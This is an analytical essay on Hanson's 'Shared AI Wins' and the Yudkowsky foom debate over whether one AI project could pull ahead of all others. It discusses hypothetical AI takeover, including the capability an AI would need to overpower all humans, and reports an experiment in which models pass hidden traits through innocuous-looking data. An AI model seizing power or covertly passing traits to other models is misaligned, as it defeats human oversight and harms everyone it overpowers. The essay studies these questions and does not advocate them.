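# Hanson's "Shared AI Wins": Will AI Progress Spread or Favour One Project?

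## What does Hanson's post argue, and what was it answering?

"Shared AI Wins" is a short post that the economist Robin Hanson published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 6 December 2008. Hanson predicts that AI designs will settle on common standards, as earlier technologies did, and that developers who share improvements through those standards will outpace anyone who works alone. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected one AI project to shoot past all the others.

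Overcoming Bias dealt with cognitive and social science, and its principal contributors from 2006 to 2009 were Hanson and Yudkowsky, according to the encyclopaedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Hanson teaches at George Mason University. His staff page there, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists degrees in physics and philosophy and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, so he was not a complete outsider to AI. Yudkowsky worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on the theory of AIs that improve themselves and on how to give such an AI safe goals. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints around fifty posts from the exchange, most of them written within five weeks in November and December 2008, with a few by the guest authors Carl Shulman and James Miller. According to LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009,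 the two argued over the same themes in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

### Fast, but where?

Despite their long disagreement, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that few events in history would match its impact. Both also expected very fast growth once it came. Yudkowsky expected "foom", a very fast rise in an AI's abilities, driven by the AI improving itself, over weeks or even hours. Hanson reasoned from the long history of economic growth, which he saw as periods of steady growth broken by a few sudden accelerations, such as the arrival of farming and then of industry. If the pattern held, he thought, the next acceleration might leave the world economy doubling every week to every month.

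Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky noted in "Recursive Self-Improvement" that most critics of foom object to the word "fast", whereas Hanson objected to the word "local". In a local takeoff, rapid growth happens inside one project, which leaves all others far behind. In a global takeoff, the growth is spread over many projects that trade with each other and learn from each other. In "Setting the Stage", Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 10%. The 10% was only a lower bound, since Yudkowsky himself called a fast, local jump "likely".

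### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had opened the debate with a thought experiment about a company. Tools sometimes improve one another in a circle, with tool A improving tool B, which improves tool C, which improves tool A. When the circle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve quickly for a while. "Fund UberTool?" imagines a firm, UberTool, that has identified such a set and asks an investor for millions to fund a rapid burst of mutual improvement. UberTool plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements for its own tool developers to use. It will stop only when its costs have fallen so low that it can enter and dominate most industries at once. Hanson asks what would convince you that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history have changed the growth rate of the world economy.

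The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's work. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he then led a skilled team that did this for years. In 1968 he demonstrated the results to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, including the first mouse the public had seen, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart never claimed that his team would take over the world, but Hanson thought that if a head start in self-improving tools could ever put a small group far ahead of everyone else, this group had about as good a chance as any. The team displaced nobody, and it dispersed after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

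In "Friendly Teams", Hanson explains Engelbart's failure using most of the argument he would make three weeks later. He says that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ideas, and that these insights usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tools. Engelbart therefore didn't fail because he lacked a few key ideas, and a brief look at modern software would hardly have helped him.

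Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", because better tools didn't change the brains of Engelbart's engineers, while an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking. Another weakness of the case is that UberTool hides its improvements, whereas Engelbart demonstrated his publicly. His story is decent evidence that an early lead in a fertile technology need not keep growing. But it doesn't test a secretive project against a community that shares, a contest Hanson later predicted the sharers would win.

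### What makes one competitor pull far ahead

In "Friendliness Factors", posted on 16 November, Hanson lists fifteen things that affect how far the best firm in a race to make a new product will finish ahead of the second best or the average. Four of them matter for the later post. Information leaks narrow the gap, because rivals copy the leader. Shared standards narrow it further, because a rival whose product works in much the same way can understand a leak and use it. Cumulative advantage widens the gap, because small leads grow if winning one round helps a firm win the next. What Hanson calls lumpy design also widens it. When quality depends on a few crucial choices, a firm that gets them right finishes far ahead, whereas luck and skill average out over many small choices. Lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps, comes up repeatedly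 in the dispute.

Hanson then applied the list to history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other form on Earth, an extreme case of winner-take-all. Farming and industry produced far smaller gaps between winners and losers. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking much more easily, partly because people had come to share more standards. Yudkowsky replied that he agreed with every factor and added some of his own. The one he cared about most was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output turns back into an input. They accepted the same forces but disagreed about their size, which helps explain why neither could refute the other with an example.

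Hanson's post also reflects his thinking in "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay he excerpted during the debate. In it he complains that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient units, such as space colonies that make everything they need, desktop factories with no suppliers, and a small group whose private breakthrough lets it take over everything. He suspects that people imagine these because our ancestors lived in small, self-sufficient tribes. He grants that isolated groups become more capable over time, but says that connected groups do too and stay far ahead. This might explain why people find a local takeoff plausible, but it doesn't refute the idea. The essay does show how strong Hanson's starting presumption against it was.

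### Why Yudkowsky thought improvements would stay put

Yudkowsky attacked that presumption directly on 3 December, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He first described the future he thought Hanson expected, warning that he might have it wrong. In that future, a large and varied population of specialised AIs, rather than a single AI that does everything, would trade knowledge and skills. Together with their owners and the surrounding economy, they would go through a collective foom. He then explained why he thought this would not happen.

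Yudkowsky's main reason was that AIs cannot easily trade what they have learned. Suppose two AIs each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so those thoughts are in effect in two different languages. The AIs could begin to match their concepts by looking at the same apple together, but that is slow, and Yudkowsky thought it hard even for two copies of the same program. It is far harder for AIs with different designs.

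He pointed out that in 2008 a programmer writing a chess player could get a database of stored games, but the program still had to do its own learning from that raw data. Nobody sold learned results that a buyer could plug into a new system. Cheap computing was a further problem for Hanson's view, because the less it costs to learn from examples, the less reason anyone has to import somebody else's results.

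Yudkowsky argued that the same barrier applies to improvements in an AI's own code. A system can change its own source code much more easily than it can sell the change to a system built differently. General algorithms are easier to transfer, though he saw only a few that had come into wide use. An AI that could take in another system's algorithm, understand its purpose and rebuild it for itself would already be doing AI research, and he expected the takeoff to have begun by then. He concluded that improvements would stay where they were made and compound there.

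Two concessions in this argument turned out to matter. Yudkowsky allowed an exception for AIs of similar design that somebody had deliberately built to trade with each other. He also admitted that he was describing the field as it was: things might go differently later, but it would be up to Hanson to make that case. (He had a fallback as well, that a population of AIs trading freely among themselves would still leave human beings behind. Hanson does not take it up in "Shared AI Wins".)

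Hanson had reason to accept the challenge, because he had already said what would change his mind. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", on 4 December, he wrote that he expected the next jump in growth to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing information were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than like those around farming and industry. Farming could spread because neighbours could copy it, whereas chimpanzees could not copy humans. If Yudkowsky was right about the apple, different AIs might be as unable to share information as humans and chimpanzees were, and by Hanson's own test the takeoff would then be local.

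### The argument of "Shared AI Wins"

Hanson argues in the post that AI designs will not stay very different, though he does not deny that AIs with very different designs would struggle to trade.

Hanson begins by arguing that almost every new technology first appears in a wide variety of styles and then converges on a form that later seems obvious. He lists some might-have-beens: steam-powered cars, mail sent through pneumatic tubes, the memex (a desk-sized personal library that never got beyond a description), and Engelbart's computer tools. Imagined technologies vary the most, because nothing has weeded any out yet.

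Then people start to build and use the things, and slowly learn what works better. Meanwhile, popular approaches gain from being popular, partly because products made in large numbers cost less per unit and partly because of network effects. A telephone, for example, is worth more when more people own one that can connect to it. These advantages lock in a few approaches. Competitors turn to smaller variations around them, and those who keep odd standards become marginal.

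Yudkowsky had said he could hardly imagine two AIs built on the designs shown at any conference on artificial general intelligence trading what they had learned. Hanson replies that this is to be expected, because "visionaries" always pursue incompatible approaches, while people who write commercial software try much harder to match standards and share code. On this reading, the variety Yudkowsky saw was a sign that the field was young, and it would shrink once people built AI for paying customers.

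Hanson's reply is good because it gives a general reason to expect the premise behind Yudkowsky's argument to fail. But he supports that reason with only a handful of examples. He doesn't measure how often technologies converge, how long convergence takes, or how often two or three rival standards survive side by side. Convergence also helps his case only if it happens before some project takes off, and he offers no evidence in the post about which would come first.

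### Why a loner would need so much content

Hanson's argument also depends on the claim that capable AI requires an enormous amount of content, more than one group could gather alone. If a clever design were enough, common standards would make little difference.

He defined his terms a day later, in "Wrapping Up". A system's architecture is its most important and least modular features, which nobody can change without disturbing everything else. Its content is its small modular features, which people can add or swap one at a time. In the comments under the post, Hanson clarified that by "content" he meant anything within an architecture that helps a system focus its attention well, including expectations about which patterns are worth looking for, and not chiefly facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". On his account, a child inherits a good deal of this content in its genes and gets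 much of the rest from adults who direct its attention.

Hanson's example of an AI project that took content seriously is Cyc, led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Cyc is a very large store of everyday knowledge that people enter by hand, in a notation close to formal logic, so that a program can draw conclusions from it. Lenat got the idea from his earlier program Eurisko, which could modify some of its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI yet built. It improved itself somewhat and then stalled. In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson says Lenat concluded that researchers overrate architecture and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat's remedy was to type in knowledge until the system knew enough to ask questions, read, and learn for itself. Hanson adds that anyone who thinks Lenat made the best AI ever should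 consider the lesson Lenat drew from it.

Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha also intended Cyc to be shared, writing in 1993 that they were building a "shared information resource" for many programs to draw on. Hanson thought AI researchers started every project from scratch because they cared more about writing papers than building real systems, and Cyc was meant to break that habit. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats.

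Yudkowsky thought there was next to nothing in Cyc to import. He said that replacing every English word in it with a random symbol would show that the program knew nothing about the real world. Hanson answered that the same replacement would wreck anybody's conversation. Cyc was also an awkward example of sharing, since outsiders could freely use only a subset of it, called OpenCyc, and critics had complained that the project was too private. Hanson's argument did not depend on Cyc. He writes in the post that its content "may or may not" start a community of sharers. If emulations of human brains came before hand-coded AI, which he thought more likely, the contents of those emulations might start one instead.

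He is much less guarded about the alternative, calling it "pure fantasy" that one could create human-level intelligence "by just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture". He argues that nobody could build a working cell, an ecosystem or a developed economy that way, because such things need a great deal of good content as well as good structure.

Hanson spelled out the comparison in a 2010 post, "Is the City-ularity Near?". He imagines geniuses who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, design a perfect one, and grow rich and powerful enough to enslave everybody else. Nobody worries about this, because nobody thinks cities work by a theory. They work because people have got a vast number of details right, many of which depend on each other, and he thinks minds are the same. The comparison illustrates his view but gives no independent reason to believe that minds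 resemble cities in this way. The claim about raw data was the boldest in "Shared AI Wins" and the most testable.

If AI needs a large amount of content, if many people build it up slowly, and if common standards let one group use what another has made, then a project with its own private design must produce everything itself. Hanson writes that loners who start from scratch "rarely beat established groups" that share enough standards to pool their improvements. He is describing how such contests usually go, and does not claim to have shown that a loner could never win.

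### What Hanson leaves open

Hanson's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He predicts that developers who share will beat those who work alone, but he does not say how many will share. The prediction would hold for a worldwide community of developers, or for three large firms that license each other's work and shut everyone else out. He also does not explain why a firm with a lead would choose to share. Common standards make an improvement usable by others, but they do not make its owner willing to share it. In "Wrapping Up" he says that leaks, shared code and developers' stakes in one another would limit inequality between developers, though some could remain.

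Hanson also doesn't say who would profit. Sharing may enrich whoever controls the standard, the customers, or the owners of some scarce input that every sharer needs. A week earlier, in "Total Tech Wars", he had written that new technologies tend to produce an overall gain, though some people gain more than others and some lose outright. He doesn't retract that in "Shared AI Wins". The post does not discuss whether ordinary people would be safe among many powerful AIs.

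"Shared AI Wins" also leaves open how fast AI would progress. Hanson thought that human-level AI was probably decades away, and readers sometimes take him to have expected slow progress. But in "Wrapping Up" he describes a large community of developers with common standards and shared content, and says that their whole sector of the economy "might grow very quickly". He finds it hard to imagine one project there getting far ahead of the rest. An economy that doubled every month would be consistent with "Shared AI Wins", provided that no single project produced that growth alone.

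## How did Yudkowsky reply, and where does the argument depend on more than sharing?

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under the post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He challenged Hanson's claim that nobody could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. He admitted that babies were "generally a terrible analogy", but asked whether a growing baby gets raw data, data that its parents have already processed, or standardised data. If babies get raw data, every human being seems to be a counterexample to Hanson's claim.

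Hanson agreed that a baby has raw data and a good architecture, but he also counted the guidance it gets from its genes and from adults as content. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI in much the same way, but with far less built in when it first runs. Natural selection had to encode in genes everything humans start with, while programmers could write some of what an AI needs as ordinary code and the AI could work out more while running. He thought an AI would mostly need priors at the start, which are the expectations a learner holds before it has seen any evidence. It would also need some basic machinery for updating its beliefs on evidence, representing causes and drawing logical conclusions.

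Hanson was happy to include that machinery if someone could do it cleanly, but he didn't think it would get an AI very far, because the AI would still have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

By then they were arguing about how much genes and adults contribute, and the example of babies can't settle that because every baby has both. In the 2011 debate at Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, that at least 90% of it is junk, and that the rest has to build the whole body as well as the brain. On those figures, the inborn part is at most 75 megabytes. This is a fair argument against a huge innate store, though even a small amount of guidance can still be very hard to find. It doesn't address what children get from adults, which Hanson was also counting.

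### Insight or a mass of details

On 7 December Yudkowsky posted "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", about people who hope to build AI without understanding intelligence. He listed five of their plans:

- buy a computer that performs as many operations per second as the brain, and run the best neural networks on it
- wait for the internet to become complex enough to think
- type in a very large number of common-sense facts, as the Cyc project was doing
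- scan a human brain and copy it part by part
- evolve an AI by brute force

He granted that the last two would work eventually, given enough resources. But he thought all five let people avoid the real problem, and he compared them to alchemy. Alchemists memorised long lists of things one could do with acid until scientists worked out what was going on, "and then things got much easier to do". On this view, much of the content that Hanson expected a community to build up might be like those lists, and a team with the right theory could skip it.

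Hanson commented that insight is powerful but that "some systems can just be a mass of details", which nobody can master without mastering the details. He said anyone counting on future insights should ask how often they turn up and how many AI would need, and he found the record so far discouraging. Yudkowsky wanted to ask first whether compact insights into intelligence exist at all and then, if they do, how large a group it would take to find them and how long.

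A LessWrong reader later raised a different objection in the discussion thread *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. "You can build things you don't understand," the reader wrote, arguing that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that beat the alternatives. This is a problem for both Yudkowsky and Hanson, because a team that can train a system without understanding it may not need Yudkowsky's deep theory and doesn't need a community to enter Hanson's details by hand. The field also went on to follow roughly the first plan on Yudkowsky's list, neural networks on very large computers.

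### How many insights would a takeover need?

Hanson called locality "the real sticking point" in "Wrapping Up", which he posted the same day. His scenario, in which developers share standards and content and no project gets far ahead, also depends on AIs improving mainly by gaining more and better content, at a rate set mostly by how much they already have, and on architecture having only a minor influence.

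Given those conditions, it is hard to disagree with Hanson, but his conclusion depends mostly on the one about architecture. If architecture mattered a lot, a project with a much better one could use all the shared content and still pull ahead. Hanson saw this, and wrote that the whole dispute probably came down to how powerful architecture is and how quickly people can find insights into it.

Hanson then supposed that there were twenty deep insights, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness and so gave the project just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they would multiply effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million, which Hanson thought was "nowhere near enough" for one AI to take over the world. Yudkowsky's argument would need many more insights or much stronger ones, but Hanson saw the same few architectural ideas recurring in AI research.

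In "What Core Argument?", posted on 10 December, Hanson explained why a factor of a million would be too little. He guessed that for an AI to take over, its total capacity to do things, something like economic output, would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^20 within about a week. There are roughly 10^10 people, so an AI able to overpower all of them would need about 10^10 times one person's capacity, and it would start with far less than one person's.

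Yudkowsky said that an improvement of twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology and could build things molecule by molecule. He expected people to spend some years bringing an AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it reached nanotechnology, and by more afterwards.

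Twenty doublings multiply an AI's effectiveness by about a million, or six orders of magnitude. Hanson offered that number of doublings as hopelessly few, but it would take an AI from Yudkowsky's critical point to nanotechnology, even at the top of Yudkowsky's range. To reach Hanson's 10^20, each of the twenty insights would have to multiply the AI's effectiveness by ten instead of two. The comparison is rough, because Yudkowsky didn't say what his orders of magnitude measured. Still, much of the disagreement over the number of insights was about how much an AI had to improve.

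Yudkowsky thought large improvements were available because human thinking is so visibly bad. He said scientists spend most of their mental effort on red herrings, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom, and reckoned that cutting the waste would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Hanson had the better of this exchange, because visible flaws suggest that better minds are possible but don't show how quickly one project could find the improvements.

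The next day, in "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky loosened his claim about speed. His original definition, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, had a foom taking weeks or hours, but he now wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. He thought a week sounds short only to humans, since a 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 serial operations in a week and about 10^17 in two years.

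Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". The concession weakens his case more than his reply suggests. In two years employees change jobs, ideas spread and rivals copy what they can see, so a slow foom stays local only if the project keeps its secrets.

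### Ten more insights, or one master trick

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger part of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided by the end.

Yudkowsky made his own estimate of how many insights were missing. He took the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality as one insight and asked how many more of that size people would need, given what an encyclopedia of cognitive science showed they already understood. His answer was "probably about ten more". He was sure it wasn't one or a thousand and doubted it was a hundred, but he admitted that this was more intuition than measurement. His ten were insights people must have before they can build the AI,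 whereas Hanson's twenty were steps by which a working system would then grow.

Hanson argued, as he had about Engelbart's tools, that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements, as when locomotives gradually got faster and more efficient. He expected AI to improve the same way. Older AI researchers had told him that new architectures were mostly old ones under new names. He thought recent successes such as Watson, the computer that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, owed more to cheap hardware and to combining many small contributions than to any new design.

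Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the chimpanzee. Chimps have almost the same brain areas as humans, and only about five million years of evolution separate the two species, yet a chimp cannot become a scientist however it is raised. A modest change in brain architecture seemed to have made an enormous difference. Hanson agreed that something important had changed but attributed it to culture, because humans could use language to pass on what they learned and so accumulate knowledge. He asked how many more changes of that size remained.

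Yudkowsky then made what is probably his best objection to "Shared AI Wins". He said Hanson's argument requires both that a mind needs a lot of content and that there is "no master trick to learning or producing content". He gave science as an example of such a trick, since the experimental method let people build up chemistry and biology much faster than earlier civilisations had learned anything. An AI with a better trick could collect for itself the content that Hanson expected a whole community to supply. Hanson again cited the literature on innovation in reply, but that literature is about how human brains accumulate knowledge, so it is weak evidence about a system that learns in some other way.

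A few days later, in "Debating Yudkowsky", Hanson wrote that a local takeoff would require one team's new architecture to let its AI find further insights more efficiently than all the teams that share their results put together. He considered this very unlikely. He also refused to count the speed of silicon chips, or an AI's ability to edit its own code, as part of that team's advantage, because every rival would have those too. This is a good reply to anyone who argues for a local takeoff simply from the speed of computers.

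Hanson admitted one way that a great deal of content could arrive at once, through the emulation of a human brain. An emulation is useless until it is right, and then it has everything the person knew. If computing were already cheap when the first emulation worked, the team that made it could run many copies very fast and get a long way ahead. Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive by then. But the example shows that progress can be lumpy even when a mind needs an enormous amount of content, provided somebody can copy it whole.

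### Taking without giving

Yudkowsky's project was never as isolated as the loner in "Shared AI Wins", who starts again from scratch. At Jane Street he described a team that adds a few private insights to what everybody else has published, builds an AI in its basement, and lets the AI take whatever it can use from the internet. When someone in the audience pointed out that researchers have reasons to release partial results, he said his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private "and hope that everyone else releases their results". People laughed, but the strategy is coherent.

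Hanson tried to show what such a team would give up. He said a programming language with many users improves faster than one with few because more people work on it. Yudkowsky suspected that Jane Street used its own language. Someone answered that the language was "esoteric" rather than proprietary, and Hanson acknowledged a trade-off. A private tool can fit its owner's needs exactly, but fewer people will improve it.

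Hanson's main answer was that secrets leak. A software company that settles in Silicon Valley accepts that departing employees will take its secrets with them, because it gains other companies' secrets the same way. Yudkowsky replied that this was only a lesser form of publication. He couldn't think of any group of firms that traded research among themselves and kept it from everyone else. He asked whether there was an industry whose members could punish a firm for using their innovations while hiding its own. Hanson didn't name one, and said that people in every industry try to keep secrets and fail. Yudkowsky said that they could succeed if they spent more, as the US National Security Agency does. Hanson asked why, in that case, firms don't spend more.

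Hanson also argued that the effect of leaks depends on the number of insights. If a team and its rivals each have thirty insights the other lacks, ideas leak both ways and nobody gets far ahead. If only one insight matters, it is much more likely that one team will have it and the others won't.

### A worked example

The following example is the writer's own, and its numbers are invented. Ten firms build AI. Each month, the leader finds improvements worth 2%, and each of the other nine finds improvements worth 1%. A share *s* of each firm's improvements reaches every other firm and works there. For simplicity, the percentages add rather than compound, and no two firms find the same improvement.

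If everyone shares, the leader grows by its own 2 plus *s* from each of nine firms, or 2 + 9*s*. Each of the others grows by its own 1, plus *s* from each of eight firms, plus 2*s* from the leader, or 1 + 10*s*. The leader's advantage is 1 − *s*, which shrinks as sharing increases. If the leader takes but doesn't give, the others lose the 2*s* and grow by 1 + 8*s*, and the leader's advantage becomes 1 + *s*. A leader that neither takes nor gives grows by 2. With half of all improvements spreading (*s* = 0.5), the monthly figures are:

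| What the leader does | Leader's growth | Each other firm's growth | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares like the others | 6.5% | 6% | 0.5 points |
| Takes but does not give | 6.5% | 5% | 1.5 points |
| Neither takes nor gives | 2% | 5% | −3 points |

The bottom row shows Hanson's loner, and Hanson is right about it. The loner falls behind once *s* is above one eighth. At *s* = 0.5, it would need to find improvements worth 5% a month to keep up, five times what an ordinary firm finds.

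The middle row shows Yudkowsky's basement team. It grows at the same rate whether or not it shares, so it has no reason to share if it wants to stay ahead. From an equal start, ten years at these rates would put a leader that shares about 1.8 times ahead of the others, and one that hoards about 5.5 times ahead. The hoarder even benefits from sharing among the other nine firms, because it can draw on all nine while each of them can draw on only eight.

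Leaks can close the gap only if they are large. If a share *l* of the hoarder's improvements leaks, its advantage is 1 + *s* − 2*l*. At *s* = 0.5, the other firms keep pace only if at least three quarters of its improvements leak. They could instead shut the hoarder out and move it to the bottom row, which is the kind of punishment Yudkowsky had asked about. So the claim that sharing beats isolation does not by itself rule out a runaway leader. Hanson's argument also depends on the leader's secrets leaking, or on the other firms being able to exclude a firm that won't share.

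Yudkowsky would object to the fixed 2%. He expected the leader's own rate to climb as its AI got better at improving itself, until it could outgrow the other nine without their help. He still relied on this in his 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which cites "Shared AI Wins". But he respected Hanson's argument that AI designs might become less diverse, and he noted that chess programs had improved faster once open-source developers shared their algorithms. Together these had moved him "significantly" towards thinking that a shared takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

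Yudkowsky still leaned towards one project pulling ahead, mainly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh most other factors. He illustrated this with an extreme case that he didn't think was plausible, in which a trick gives its finder superintelligence and nanotechnology within five seconds. No rival would find the trick in the same five seconds, and the finder would have no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars. With more ordinary returns, he thought, the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide it, and a project with enough money, computers and good researchers might pull ahead alone even in a world where AI would otherwise have advanced on many fronts at once.

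## Have AI projects come to share designs and content, and has any pulled away?

Hanson's prediction that AI designs would converge has come true, and it did so before any project had taken off, which helps his argument. Nearly every leading language model whose design outsiders can inspect is a transformer, a neural network that splits its input into small pieces and, in layer after layer, lets each piece take in information from other relevant pieces. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation. Developers now also use it for images, speech and computer code, so an improvement made for one purpose often helps with the others.

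Most of the remaining variety is the kind Hanson described, with competitors making small changes to an accepted design. When the Chinese company Moonshot built its model Kimi K2 in 2025, it took the published design of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese rival's model, and changed a few quantities. It raised the number of "experts", sub-networks of which the model uses only a few at a time, from 256 to 384. It also halved the number of attention heads, the components that determine which pieces of text are relevant to each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their best models, so there is less evidence of convergence among the most capable models.

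In his 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, "which only share genes within a species". Since then, most of the field has come to share designs and content, much as members of a single species share genes.

### Human content, but nobody typed it in

Cyc, the hand-built store of common knowledge that Hanson admired, turned out to be unnecessary. It has grown to about 25 million statements, and its owner still has customers, but the leading language models import nothing from it. By 2011 Hanson had become a little less confident in Cyc, writing that it might not have enough content yet, or might have the wrong content or format. "Shared AI Wins" never depended on Cyc, so Cyc's failure weakens the post only a little.

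His dismissal of learning from raw data as "pure fantasy" is harder to defend. A language model gets most of its ability from predicting the next piece of text across a large part of everything people have written. Nobody labels that text or breaks it into facts. On a plain reading, developers have made a lot of progress by doing what Hanson said could not be done.

Hanson's defenders can answer that the training text was never raw data, because books, manuals, arguments and computer programs are the "human content heritage" that he told Yudkowsky an AI would have to inherit. Choosing the text also takes skill, because developers must decide how much should be code, how much should be in languages other than English, and what to leave out. Google's 2023 paper on its model PaLM 2 credited 18 people for work on data, more than it credited for the architecture.

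The second reading is fair about what AI needed, but it doesn't support Hanson's view of how AI would get it. He thought a community of AI developers would slowly build content and share it in standard formats. In fact the content was already on the internet, and each company could collect it without help from the others. Developers are unwilling to share the work they do on it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models that anyone can download and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

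### The game that needed no human teachers

In October 2017, it seemed for a while that AI might not need human content. DeepMind, a Google company, had built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. After three days it was stronger than any person. It was also simpler than the earlier AlphaGo, with one neural network instead of two.

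Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. People had spent centuries working out how to play Go and teaching it to children, and AlphaGo Zero played better without any of that knowledge. He argued that the value of accumulated human knowledge had therefore not prevented a sudden improvement in this case. He added that a single laboratory had pulled ahead without buying components from a market of specialised firms. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any human, without rewriting themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't foreseen this and had lost money betting against it, because progress had been even faster than his own view implied.

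Hanson replied that computer science has always produced simple, general tools that far outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, and he had never claimed that there were no more to find. He claimed that software for a broad range of work needs complicated combinations of these tools, in which the mass of detail matters more than the architecture. He thought success at one game gave very little evidence about whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across tasks as varied as the whole economy.

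Hanson was right that DeepMind's success in Go was narrow. Go has fixed rules and perfect information, and a program can easily play itself millions of times. DeepMind's later program for the video game *StarCraft II*, in which players cannot see everything, began by learning from records of human matches. DeepMind's lead in Go didn't last long. It had published its method, and in May 2018 Facebook released its own working version for anyone to download.

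But Hanson also wrote in his reply that the best evidence would come from broad AI systems, once they existed, and from how complex they proved to be. Language models are now the broadest systems, and they partly support both men. A single, simple design covers an enormous range of tasks, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Yet Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the design is useless until training has set them. A short program with a trillion learned numbers is hard to count for either side in a debate about architecture and content.

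### Can one model use what another has learned?

Developers today have three common ways around the difficulty that Yudkowsky illustrated with two AIs and an apple.

The simplest way for AI projects to share content is to copy a whole model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and a developer can then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of a special task. The new model keeps nearly all the knowledge in the original, and the developer does only a small part of the training. Developers can also merge models. If two teams fine-tune the same model for different purposes, simply averaging the two sets of parameters sometimes gives a model with both skills. The third way is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Distillation works even when the models have quite different designs, because the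 developer needs only the outputs.

Merging generally works only for models that started from the same parameters and shared at least the early part of their training. Two transformers that started separately may store the same information, but they arrange it differently, so averaging their parameters usually produces nonsense.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that models with a common origin can pass content to each other through data in which no human reader would notice it. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to remove anything except numbers, then trained a second copy of the same original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. When the two models came from different originals, the preference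 generally did not carry over.

Another 2025 experiment points the other way. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, by Jha and colleagues, studied models that turn a passage of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Different models produce quite different lists for the same passage. The researchers trained a translator to convert one model's lists into another's without showing it the same passage in both forms. In the best cases, the translated lists had a similarity of 0.92 to the correct ones, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The translator could also match more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without an error.

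This counts against the apple argument, because it suggests that separately trained models arrange meanings in much the same way. But an embedding is a summary of a passage, so translating it gives one model another's representation of the text, not the other's skill at physics or programming.

The leading laboratories mostly train each major new model from scratch and discard the parameters of the last one. This is surprising on Hanson's view, because if learned content is so valuable and so easy to pass on, we would expect a company to reuse at least its own. Laboratories may start over because large models learn from much the same text, so combining two adds little. This is close to Yudkowsky's point in 2008 about how easy learning is.

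### Copying without permission

Companies worry most about sharing through distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on the outputs of theirs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

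These complaints come from competitors and don't establish how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from copying. Distillation is still the kind of leak Hanson counted on at Jane Street, although he was thinking of departing employees. Anyone who sells access to a model also sells examples of how it behaves. But a rival cannot distil a model it cannot use, so a company could prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it for its own researchers, as UberTool kept its tools.

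### Who won the debate?

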